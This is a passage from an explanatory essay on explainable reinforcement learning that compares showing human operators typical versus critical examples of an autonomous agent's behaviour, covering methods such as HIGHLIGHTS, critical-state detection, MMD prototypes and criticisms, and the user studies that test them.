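# Using typical and unusual examples to teach people how an autonomous agent behaves

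## What an operator needs to know about an agent, and how that knowledge is tested

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment over many steps, such as the software that drives a car or steers a search-and-rescue robot. Its operator deploys or supervises it and can take control from it. Operators see only a small part of what an agent does. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to make such agents understandable to people. Since about 2018, they have studied which examples of an agent's behaviour to show and how much people learn from them.

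*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) describes a prospective passenger who would supervise a self-driving car and knows that it has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident. She cannot tell from this figure which situations the car would fail to handle. If one of them comes up and she expects the car to cope, she may notice the mistake too late to intervene. A longer safe record would not help her much, because she still would not know where the remaining failures lie.

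### States, actions and mental models

Most experiments on this subject use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For example, suppose a car drives along a two-lane road for ten steps. The state at each step is the car's lane and the positions of the other vehicles. The car has two possible actions, staying in its lane or changing to the other. It gains a reward of 1 for every step it completes, loses 0.5 for each lane change, and loses 100 for a crash, which ends the drive. The policy is the rule that gives the car's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of consecutive states and the car's actions in them, such as the few steps in which it comes up behind a lorry, changes lane and passes.

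The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total future reward if the agent takes that action now and then continues as usual. At the start of the drive, on an empty road, staying in lane has a Q-value of 10 and changing lane has 9.5, so the choice hardly matters. If a lorry directly ahead has just braked hard and the other lane is free, changing lane still has a Q-value of 9.5, but staying has −100. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard notation, in which π is the policy and Q^π(s, a) is the expected sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Many agents also discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, but the toy car does not. In practice, Q-values are learned estimates, and after poor training they can make a dangerous situation look harmless.

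The supervisor predicts what the agent will do from a mental model, her working idea of how it behaves, rather than from Q-values. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026), a review of 88 studies of such models, starts from an old distinction between knowing how a system behaves and knowing how it works inside. An operator can do a lot with only the first kind of knowledge. She can know when a car will brake, for example, without knowing anything about its neural network. Mistakes in a mental model have practical consequences. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the case of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's ignore list, and who may therefore send confidential data to an outside company without noticing.

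A good mental model should lead to calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches how well the agent performs in each kind of situation. People who trust the agent too little, as Huang and colleagues note, interfere needlessly and lose much of what it could do for them, and people who trust it too much leave it alone in situations it cannot handle. If a car is excellent on motorways and poor at unmarked crossings, someone with roughly the right overall confidence in it could still trust it too little on motorways and too much at crossings. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) extends the point to cars that also talk to their drivers, where a good conversation after a failed manoeuvre could restore the driver's acceptance before the car's driving has improved.

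### From one decision to a whole strategy

Much of the work on explaining AI systems deals with single decisions after they are made. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) instead proposed telling people in advance what an agent is likely to do across a range of situations. A fuller version, *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir et al., 2019), illustrates the difference with an agent that recommends medical treatment. An explanation of one decision gives the reasons for prescribing a particular drug to a particular patient, while a summary of the strategy shows which treatment the agent would choose for each of various patients. A clinician deciding how far to rely on the agent needs something like the summary.

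The most common way to convey a whole policy is to make the rule itself readable, for example as a decision tree. Saulières's literature search, which ran to 2024, found 88 works that do this and 29 on policy summaries. A summary is less demanding, because people watch the agent act and don't need to follow its reasoning. But they have to work out for themselves what it does in situations the examples don't cover, and Amir and colleagues say people are poorly equipped for this. Earlier research on human-computer interaction had found that users' mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people have trouble "running" them to predict behaviour. There are also far too many possible states for anyone to review. Even an experienced driver may never have thought about many of the situations a car could meet, such as a tyre exploding on a nearby vehicle.

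Amir and colleagues' agenda divides the task into choosing which states to show, describing them in terms that mean something to the user, and building an interface through which the user can ask for more. They list several considerations for choosing states without settling on one. A summary could favour states where the decision has a large effect, cover the widest range of states, or reflect how often each state occurs. If the user is choosing between two agents, it could focus on states where the two would act differently. They also want the summary to tell the user how likely each situation is, which clips alone do not do. In the 2018 paper, they acknowledge that such criteria might conflict.

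Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, turned the choice of examples into a formal problem. The starting material is a set of execution traces, which are records of the agent's runs, real or simulated. From these one chooses a set of k trajectories,

T = ⟨t₁, …, t_k⟩,

where each trajectory consists of l consecutive states and the agent's action in each:

⟨(s_i, a_i), …, (s_{i+l−1}, a_{i+l−1})⟩.

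The number k reflects the limited time and attention that a person can give to reviewing the agent. Showing complete runs would waste most of that time and attention (Amir and Amir mention a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour), and viewers might give up before anything important happened. The length l provides context, because a single state and action are hard to interpret without what came before and after them. Amir and Amir set k to 5 and l to 40 in their experiments with an agent playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man, so participants saw 200 steps selected from 50 simulated games.

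This formulation limits the size of the summary but does not determine which set of k trajectories is best. Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, picks moments at which a wrong action would greatly harm the agent's performance, but they note that diversity and frequency are also possible criteria. Amir and colleagues suggest that one could instead look for the smallest summary that guarantees, for example, a certain coverage of the possible states.

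### How researchers test a mental model

How good a selection of examples is depends on what people can do after seeing it. Researchers often don't check this. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières checked for user studies, 55 included one. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) argues that such studies should measure behaviour, and sets out the strengths and weaknesses of several measures. The most important measures for examples are how well people choose between agents, predict what an agent will do, and decide when to take over from it.

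Amir and Amir tested people by asking them to choose between agents. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man players for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which gave average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two players at a time and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct choice. The test has a clear right answer and resembles a decision that buyers of such systems face. However, someone can pass it knowing little about the agents. Guessing succeeds half the time, and some participants justified their choice by how much of the maze was already clear in the clip, which is at best an indirect sign of how the agent plays. A correct choice also does not show that the person knows where the better agent fails. *From Actions to Words* (2025), a study of written policy summaries, uses a similar test in which participants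 watch short videos of three agents and match a summary to one of them. This checks whether the summary is distinctive, but it does not test whether participants know the agent's weaknesses either.

Predicting what an agent will do is closer to the supervisor's task. In the simplest test, the participant sees a state that was not among the examples and says what the agent will do next. Gyevnar and Towers give the example of a small grid world in which an agent controls a soldier guarding villagers from skeletons. The participant must say whether the soldier will move north, south, east or west, or attack. The answer is easy to check but can also be easy to guess, and a correct guess about one step shows little about how well the participant understands an agent that takes hundreds of steps to reach its goal. Researchers therefore also ask people to predict a longer trajectory, identify the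 goal, or say whether the agent will succeed.

These variants can give different results. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), participants watched ten runs of an agent that started in one room of a grid world, then answered questions about runs that started in another. Some had to recognise the agent's behaviour from the new starting point, and their average accuracy ranged from 4% to 36% depending on how the researchers had chosen the examples. Others had to predict whether the agent would reach its goal, and their average accuracy ranged only from 63% to 69%. The groups were small, with 10 to 21 participants per condition, but a researcher who had asked only about reaching the goal would have concluded that the choice of examples made little difference.

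Average accuracy across states can also mislead. If the test states come from ordinary driving, a person who predicts the car correctly on every quiet stretch but wrongly at every blocked crossing will score very well. Amir and colleagues suggest computing accuracy separately for common states and for important ones, which would expose this problem. Predicting an action also does not require knowing whether it is a good one, so a supervisor may foresee that the car will pull out without realising that this is a mistake.

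Deciding when to take control requires both prediction and judgement. Huang and colleagues showed participants a set of states and asked in which ones they would take over from the agent. A person should take over only when the choice of action matters and the agent is likely to get it wrong. In a study with 72 people and the game Pong, participants rarely took over in harmless states, but almost half of those who had watched the agent act correctly in critical situations still chose to take over in similar ones. The test has to penalize needless takeovers, because otherwise someone who always took over would get a perfect score.

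Of the three tests, this one is closest to the operator's actual job, but participants' answers depend on how cautious they are and how well they know the task, as well as on what they have learned about the agent. A question about a selected state also draws attention to that state, whereas a supervisor at the wheel has to notice it unprompted and react in time. Measuring how well a person and an agent perform together would avoid some of these problems, though Gyevnar and Towers caution that a team can do well at a task even if no explanation helped.

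### Why self-rated understanding is a poor substitute

Asking people whether they understand an agent takes much less effort than testing them. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested how far their answers can be trusted. The researchers trained Ms. Pac-Man agents on four reward functions: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing lives as fast as possible. A hundred participants saw explanations of an agent's decisions and had to pick its goal. They were right 53.0% of the time when the explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training, but 28.7% of the time when it was a verbal description of the agent's next action, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet they rated their understanding of the two kinds of explanation almost equally, at 3.56 and 3.50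 on a five-point scale.

Confidence in individual answers was a somewhat better guide to accuracy in some cases. With the videos, people who felt confident were right more often than people who felt unconfident. This was not true of the next-action descriptions, where only 20.8% of the 48 answers that participants marked "very confident" were correct. The study asked just four questions per explanation method, and some participants said the task had confused them, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. Still, Amir and Amir had found a similar mismatch years earlier. In one comparison between agents, participants chose better after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips, but their confidence did not differ.

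Amir and Amir's guess about the cause is that people who watch a short summary may think it sufficient because they do not know what it left out. If they are right, this problem affects every method that teaches by example. More generally, people tend to believe they understand a system in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) links this illusion to both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI. Ratings can also understate how much a summary helps. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary improved people's answers about how several agents coordinate, but the 20 participants only slightly preferred it to a more familiar flowchart layout. Ratings do show what people like and find tiring, which affects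 whether they will use a summary at all.

Researchers disagree about which examples would best prepare operators for tests like these. Some favour typical behaviour, arguing that an operator who knows what the agent usually does can predict most of what it will do. Others would use the limited time to show critical states, where the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome. There is also a case for showing failures and rare situations, because operators have to step in when these occur and are least likely to see them through ordinary watching. Machine teaching chooses the examples that best lead a modelled learner to a known target, so the selection depends on how that learner reasons. Some researchers doubt that examples are enough, and would add explanations or let operators practise with the agent before supervising it.

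## The case for showing typical behaviour

Operators spend most of their time watching an agent do ordinary things, which is a strong argument for teaching them with ordinary examples. Suppose an operator can watch fifty clips of a self-driving car before she starts to supervise it. If the clips show it keeping its lane, slowing for junctions and overtaking lorries about as often as it does on the road, she can predict what it will do for most of a normal drive, and she gets some idea of how often each situation comes up. Fifty clips of near-misses might teach her more about emergencies, but they would not teach her how often to expect one.

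Typical examples also do not depend on anyone's judgement of what is interesting. Developers who pick clips by hand may choose ones that make their agent look good, or failures they already know about. An algorithm that selects important moments needs a measure of importance, and if it uses the agent's own Q-values, it can miss dangerous moments where those values are wrong. A random sample can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for, if that behaviour is common enough.

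*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of language models, supports this argument. The researchers took a uniform sample of real conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply in each, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the sample had predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases. OpenAI also had a set of prompts collected because they had caused trouble before, which covered only forbidden content, such as sexual material. For forbidden content, the sample was right in 92% of cases and these prompts in 54%. However, one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, and for the newest model the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.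 The study shows that representative samples are good for measuring an agent, but because automated graders did the counting, it doesn't show what a person would learn from reading them.

Some evidence also suggests that vivid failures can draw attention away from everything else, though it again comes from a language model. In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026), a model reads records of an agent's runs and suggests corrections to its policy. When the runs disagreed, the model concentrated on the most striking failures, and showing it more runs could make its corrections worse. The adopted design shows the model the run with the median reward, along with the average, lowest and highest rewards and a count of successes and failures. The model therefore sees what a normal run looks like while still learning from the numbers that some runs fail.

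### Random samples and clusters

The simplest way to choose typical examples is to record many runs, cut them into clips and draw some at random. On average, each behaviour then makes up the same share of the sample as of the recordings. If a car gives way at 30% of junctions, a random sample of 50 junctions will usually include between 12 and 18 where it gives way. The person drawing the sample still has to decide what counts as one case. If a car is stuck in traffic for an hour, the recording yields 360 ten-second clips, and the operator may watch several that are almost identical. Such repetition may help explain why random and first-seen clips did poorly in the Pac-Man study by Amir and Amir.

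Clustering removes the repetition by sorting similar clips into groups and showing the operator the most central clip from each. The best-known algorithm, k-means, represents a group by its average, which may not match anything the agent did. A variant, k-medoids, uses a real case as the centre of each group. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, notes that these centres can serve as prototypes, meaning examples that represent a dataset. Clustering can also be used to select examples for qualities other than typicality. Huang and colleagues grouped the most critical 10% of a driving agent's states into ten clusters, then showed the most critical state in each.

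Showing one clip per cluster loses part of the appeal of typical examples because it hides how common each behaviour is. A group with 60% of the agent's behaviour gets the same single clip as a group with 2%. A caption giving each group's share would restore this information. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy et al., 2017) similarly attaches a weight to each prototype to indicate its importance.

### Prototypes and criticisms

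Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, choose prototypes that together resemble the whole dataset as closely as possible. They measure the resemblance by the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For n cases x₁, …, xₙ and m prototypes s₁, …, s_m drawn from them, its square is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, sⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ).

Here k is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are. A common choice gives 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The formula takes the average similarity within the dataset, subtracts twice the average similarity between the dataset and the prototypes, and adds the average similarity among the prototypes. The result is zero if the prototypes match the dataset perfectly, as measured by the kernel. The first term does not depend on the choice of prototypes, so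 minimising MMD² means finding prototypes that are close to many cases but not to each other. Kim and colleagues add prototypes one at a time, always choosing the case that most improves the match. Under certain conditions on the kernel, this provably achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement.

Suppose a car's record contains 1,000 clips: 570 of motorways, 380 of town streets and 50 of blocked crossings. To keep the arithmetic simple, let two clips have similarity 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between each kind's share of the record and its share of the prototypes. The best five prototypes are three motorway clips and two town clips, with an MMD² of about 0.004. Replacing one motorway clip with a blocked crossing raises it to 0.052, because crossings would make up 20% of the prototypes but only 5% of the record.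 With the best five, the operator gets an accurate picture of the proportions but never sees a blocked crossing.

Kim and colleagues therefore add "criticisms", the cases that the prototypes represent worst. To find them, they compute a witness function,

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, sⱼ),

which compares how common cases like x are in the dataset and among the prototypes. Criticisms are cases where f is far from zero in either direction, and an extra term in the selection rule keeps them different from one another. In the example, f is −0.03 for motorways, −0.02 for town streets and 0.05 for blocked crossings, so the first criticism is a crossing. Kim and colleagues explain in slides on the method that people tend to over-generalise, and that criticisms should counteract this by showing them the minorities in the data.

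However, a criticism need not be a rare event. If one of the 1,000 clips showed a failure unlike anything else in the record, f would be only 0.001 for that clip. The witness function gives much more weight to a neglected group of fifty clips than to a single strange one. The extra term for variety gives the strange clip a better chance of being chosen once the larger group has a criticism, but other unusual clips could be chosen instead.

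Kim and colleagues tested the method on people with photographs of animals. Each question showed six groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and the participant had to assign a new photograph to one of them. Participants answered 87.5% correctly with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with a random selection of the same size, and 56% with all the images (a hundred per group). They were fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04 minutes per question, compared with 1.37 with criticisms included. People did better with a few well-chosen images than with all of them, which is encouraging for any method of selection.

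But the study had only four participants, who each answered 18 scored questions, and Kim and colleagues call it preliminary. Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* list the number of participants among the open questions about the paper. One of its NIPS reviewers (2016) objected that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much. Another objected that the paper did not compare its criticisms with those from existing methods for finding outliers.

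A larger test of the same kind was less favourable. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, collected 1,600 valid answers from online workers who assigned an image to one of six classes, each represented by six images. Workers were right 53.2% of the time with six MMD prototypes per class, 50.6% with three prototypes and three criticisms, and 49.8% with random images. These differences are about the size of the statistical uncertainty, so it is safest to conclude that neither MMD selection clearly beat a random one. Workers did better, at 57.1%, when Stock and Cisse selected both prototypes and criticisms by how easily a small alteration changed an image classifier's answer. An operator with limited time faces the same trade-off, since every criticism takes the place of a prototype.

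### From datasets to trajectories

Kim and colleagues developed their method for datasets of separate items, such as photographs. An agent's record is a continuous stream, so someone has to decide where to cut it, how to describe each piece in numbers and when two pieces count as similar. For a self-driving car, if similarity depends only on what the road looks like, a clip in which the car brakes for a pedestrian may count as nearly identical to one in which it does not. The description therefore has to include the agent's actions, and preferably their results.

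These decisions can change the summary greatly. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, studied an agent that must drive an underpowered car out of a valley, sometimes by rocking back and forth to gain speed. They described each step by the activity of 64 units in the agent's neural network, cut the runs where this activity changed direction sharply, and clustered the segments. This gave 17 clusters, several of which mixed different behaviours. When they first compressed the 64 numbers to 13, the same runs gave 42 clusters. An operator who watched one clip per cluster would see 17 or 42 clips, depending on a technical choice unrelated to her needs. Remman and Lekkas also started the runs from an even grid of positions and speeds. This covers the possible situations well, but it means that the size of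 a cluster does not show how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

In *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning*, Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues (2024) ran a small pilot to test whether condensed trajectories helped people understand an agent better. Their program condenses an agent's run in an Atari game by clustering the screen images, taking the median state of each cluster and displaying these states in chronological order. Nine participants, all from computer science but without expertise in reinforcement learning, watched an animation and had to say which of six agents' trajectories it matched. They did this with both condensed and complete trajectories, in five games. Their accuracy, their confidence and how difficult they found the task did not differ significantly between the two types of trajectory.

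Takagi and colleagues take this as a sign that the condensed version keeps the important information. But with nine participants, the study could have missed even a substantial loss of accuracy. Participants also had to recognise a run, not predict what the agent would do in a new situation. Most found the tool useful, but one complained of having to make a "mental leap" because so many frames were missing.

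### What people learn from watching

The case for typical examples assumes that watching an agent's normal behaviour teaches people to predict it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested this with HERB, a two-armed robot, reaching for a bottle on a table. They showed 25 people videos of 13 reaches, with the bottle in positions spread evenly over most of the table, and asked them to learn how the robot moved. Before and after watching, participants imagined how HERB would reach in a given situation, then chose which of three videos matched what they had imagined.

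Participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. It reached 84% for bottle positions shown in the examples, but did not improve for positions at the edge of the task that the examples left out. The task was narrow and the examples covered it densely, so most agents should be harder to learn. Dragan and Srinivasa add that participants may have learned what to look for by taking the test beforehand, which would have inflated the gain.

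They then changed the robot's motion so that it moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, unlike a person reaching for something. A new group's accuracy started at 34% and reached only 48% after 13 examples. When the options included the original, more natural motion, more people still expected it (48%) than the motion they had just watched (43%). Other groups who saw 21 or 29 examples did no better. Accuracy fell with 29, although Dragan and Srinivasa caution that the drop may be due to chance.

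People seem to start with an idea of how a sensible agent would move, which examples adjust but do not replace. A dozen typical examples help when the agent is close to that idea. Otherwise, more typical examples may add little, and an operator would lose little if some of her clips showed other behaviour. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023), a workshop paper, interprets the 2014 procedure partly as repetition, the first step in variation theory, a theory of human learning that has been tested in classrooms. The next step is contrast, in which learners also see cases that fall outside the concept. Examples that show only one side of an agent can mislead people more than seeing no examples.

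Watching also made people bolder. In a final experiment, 16 participants stood as close to the real robot as they could while confident that its arm would not hit them. After watching the videos, they stood 7.35 inches closer on average, and eight of the 16 were then too close to be safe. The increase in people standing too close was only marginally significant, and participants may have had trouble judging real distances from video. Still, this is a risk for operators, who may think they know an agent's limits because they have watched it a lot.

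### How often a random sample contains rare behaviour

The main objection to typical examples is that they leave out the cases in which an operator most needs to step in. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n random examples include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An operator who watches 50 random clips has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 cases. To have a 95% chance, the operator would need to watch about 3,000 clips, which at ten seconds each is more than eight hours of video. Yet if the agent handles 1,000 cases a day, the behaviour will occur about once a day.

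Random sampling preserves frequencies on average over many samples, but each operator sees only one sample. Fifty clips without a failure do not show that failures are rare, because an agent that fails in nearly 6% of cases still has a 5% chance of producing fifty clean clips in a row. The few operators who see a one-in-1,000 behaviour see it in one clip out of fifty, which is twenty times its real frequency.

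Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Failures can therefore appear after release even if the test queries came from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. An operator could get such an estimate alongside her clips, but it would not show her what the failure looks like.

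Defenders of typical examples reasonably reply that a computer can process far more clips than a person can watch. Suppose it clusters 10,000 clips, about ten of which contain the one-in-1,000 behaviour. If those ten form their own cluster, an operator who watches one clip from each of ten clusters will see the behaviour. With ten random clips, her chance would be 1%. Clustering can therefore include rare behaviours without anyone specifying them in advance.

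Whether the ten clips get their own cluster depends on the algorithm. Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, showed that k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, even when the true groups are very unequal. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, gives the reason for the case of two clusters. Minimising the variation within them is equivalent to maximising

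N₁N₂ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²,

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the clusters and μ₁ and μ₂ are their centres. For a given distance between the centres, this is largest when the clusters are equal. Separating the ten rare clips from the other 9,990 gives N₁N₂ = 99,900, while an even split gives 25 million. The algorithm will therefore isolate the rare clips only if doing so puts the centres about sixteen times as far apart as an even split would.

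Asking for more clusters helps to find small groups. In an example from *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017), k-means with six clusters found the small groups in a dataset with three true groups, but split the large group into four. The operator would then have to watch four versions of the same ordinary behaviour, unless a further step merged those clusters. Methods that merge clusters can be slow on large datasets, as He notes, and methods that give extra weight to small clusters also give more weight to meaningless outliers.

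Other algorithms form a cluster only where enough similar cases lie close together, and ten clips may be too few. Takagi and colleagues used an algorithm of this type, so their summary can omit a state that the agent rarely enters. Remman and Lekkas's algorithm classified many segments as noise, and they assigned each of these to the nearest cluster. A rare behaviour assigned this way will not be the cluster's central case, so the operator will not see it.

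No setting of the algorithm helps if the behaviour is missing from the recorded runs, or if a failure looks almost the same as a success. A car that pulls out one second too late may differ very little from the hundreds of cars in its cluster that pulled out in time, and the central clip will show one of those safe cars. The designer could separate failures from successes by giving the outcome a large weight in the similarity measure. But the designer would then have to decide in advance which differences matter, and avoiding that decision was one of the main attractions of typical examples.

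## The case for showing the moments that matter most

In most states, an agent's choice of action makes little difference. On a motorway with no other vehicles nearby, a self-driving car can change its speed or position slightly without affecting how the drive ends. But if the vehicle directly ahead slams on its brakes, the car has to slow down immediately. Huang and colleagues, who give this example, argue that an operator can ignore most of what an agent does and concentrate on the few states where the choice matters. If she watched random clips instead, she would spend most of her time on driving in which almost any action would have been fine.

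The argument is that wrong predictions should be weighted by the harm they cause. Suppose an operator loses 100 points for wrongly predicting what the car will do in an emergency and 0.05 points at any other time, and that one state in 1,000 is an emergency. If she predicted everything wrongly, she would lose an average of 0.1 points per state to emergencies and 0.05 to everything else. She should therefore study emergencies first, although they make up only 0.1% of the driving. If fewer than about one state in 2,000 were an emergency, ordinary driving would account for more of the loss. The case is strongest for tasks like driving, where some mistakes are far more harmful than others, and weaker for tasks like heating a building, where many small choices add up.

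The idea comes from research on agents that teach other agents. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) asked how a trained agent should help a learner when it can give advice only a fixed number of times. They observed that games have "calmer and tenser moments" and had the teacher save its advice for the tense ones. The same amount of advice had different effects on learning depending on when the teacher gave it. Torrey and Taylor limited the advice mainly because they hoped to teach people eventually, and people have limited patience. They took their measure of importance from Clouse (1996, according to Saulières), who used it to estimate a learner's confidence.

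### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

Amir and Amir use the same measure in HIGHLIGHTS. The importance of a state is the difference between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values there:

I(s) = maxₐ Q^π(s, a) − minₐ Q^π(s, a).

For the toy car, this difference is 10 − 9.5 = 0.5 on an empty road and 9.5 − (−100) = 109.5 behind the braking lorry.

The program runs the agent through 50 simulated games and computes the importance of each state as it comes up. Once the summary contains five states, the program adds a new one only if it is more important than the least important state there, which it replaces. For example, if the summary contains states with importance 480, 430, 390, 310 and 250, a new state with importance 300 would replace the one with 250.

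Each admitted state becomes a clip of 40 states: the 29 before it, the state itself and the 10 after it. The viewer therefore sees how Pac-Man got into danger and, briefly, what happened next. To stop clips from overlapping, the program ignores the 50 states after each one it admits, so it can miss a better moment. For example, if Pac-Man gets into greater danger 20 steps after an admitted state, the program does not consider the later state, and the clip ends before reaching it. Amir and Amir process the games in a single pass to save time and memory, but they say the algorithm could easily work on complete recordings instead.

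The HIGHLIGHTS paper compares its summaries to the highlight videos that scouting agencies make of athletes. Scouts tend to pick successes, whereas HIGHLIGHTS picks moments when a lot is at stake, whether or not the agent handles them well.

The most important moments in a game may all be alike, in which case the five clips will be too. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of the algorithm, therefore compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. Suppose the clip with importance 250 in the example above shows Pac-Man about to eat a power pill, while the other four show escapes from ghosts. The basic version would replace the power-pill clip with a new escape of importance 300. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the new escape with the most similar one in the summary, say the one with importance 390, and reject it. This rule protects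 variety that is already in the summary but does little to add more, because a new kind of situation still has to be more important than the most similar state in the summary, however different the two are.

### Critical states

Huang and colleagues developed a similar approach for robots. They define a critical state as one in which the agent strongly prefers a few actions to all others, and propose two ways to find such states. One uses the entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its action probabilities are:

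H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a state, and highest if it takes all actions equally often. A state is critical if its entropy is below a chosen threshold t.

This works only if the agent acts randomly when its choice does not matter. Ordinary training gives it no reason to do so. An agent may always keep left on an empty road, in which case even the empty road will look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The agent maximises the expected value of

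Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(·|sₜ))],

where α sets the size of the bonus. It then varies its actions unless doing so would cost it more reward than the bonus is worth.

The alternative uses Q-values. A state is critical if

maxₐ Q^π(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q^π(s, a) > t,

where |A| is the number of actions. The left-hand side is how much the agent would lose, on average, by choosing an action at random instead of taking the best one. Huang and colleagues found this version more reliable in practice, because agents can earn the randomness bonus in ways that have nothing to do with the task. For example, if a simulator caps how sharply a car can turn, an agent can vary its steering commands beyond the cap without changing how it drives.

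Many critical states resemble one another, so Huang and colleagues grouped them into clusters and showed one from each. This serves the same purpose as the diversity rule in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They measured similarity by the activity in the last hidden layer of the agent's neural network, so two scenes that look different to a person can end up in the same cluster if the network processes them the same way.

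### Different measures select different moments

These measures can rank the importance of two states differently. Suppose an agent has four possible actions. In one state their Q-values are (10, 10, 10, −20), so the agent only has to avoid one bad action. In another they are (10, −5, −5, −5), and only one action is good. The table also includes the gap between the best and second-best actions, which *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) used to select HIGHLIGHTS clips for comparison with its own method. The entropy figures assume that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/5).

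| Measure | One blunder to avoid | One right action to find | Ranked as more critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest Q-value | 30 | 15 | One blunder |
| Highest minus mean Q-value | 7.5 | 11.25 | One right action |
| Highest minus second-highest Q-value | 0 | 15 | One right action |
| Entropy of the policy (lower is more critical) | 1.10 | 0.53 | One right action |

The range measures only the loss from the worst action, while the gap to the mean also depends on how many actions are bad. In the state with one blunder, a random choice has a one-in-four chance of losing 30, for an average loss of 7.5. In the state with one right action, it has a three-in-four chance of losing 15, for an average loss of 11.25.

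Which measure is better depends on the mistakes an agent is likely to make. A car crossing a bridge could always drive over the side, so the range would be large for the whole crossing. But almost any trained car will stay on the bridge, so an operator would learn little from watching it cross. A state with one right action is a better test of skill. The range is more useful if the agent sometimes does something absurd, because it is large even when only one action leads to disaster.

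All the Q-value measures can work poorly when there are many actions. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the range may not make sense in that case, because an agent would never consider the worst action. Huang and colleagues' driving agent had continuous steering commands, which they divided into 200 actions to compute its critical states. If 199 of these had a Q-value of 10 and one had −20, the range would still be 30, but the gap to the mean would be only 0.15. The gap to the second-best action would usually be close to zero, because neighbouring steering angles have almost the same effect. Amir and Amir suggest using the variance of the Q-values or a measure of regret instead.

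These measures also don't account for what the operator already knows. A car approaching a red light may score highly on all of them, but most people expect it to stop and would learn nothing from the clip. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) criticizes both entropy and the range of Q-values for this.

### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested their clips by asking people to choose the better of two Ms. Pac-Man players, which had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. In the first experiment, each of the 40 participants compared players using HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and the first five clips from each player's games, all with the score hidden. The first five clips show what someone would see if she watched from the start and stopped when she ran out of time.

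The odds of a correct choice were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If people had chosen correctly half the time with the other clips, these odds ratios would mean they were right with HIGHLIGHTS 92% of the time in the first comparison and 70% in the second.

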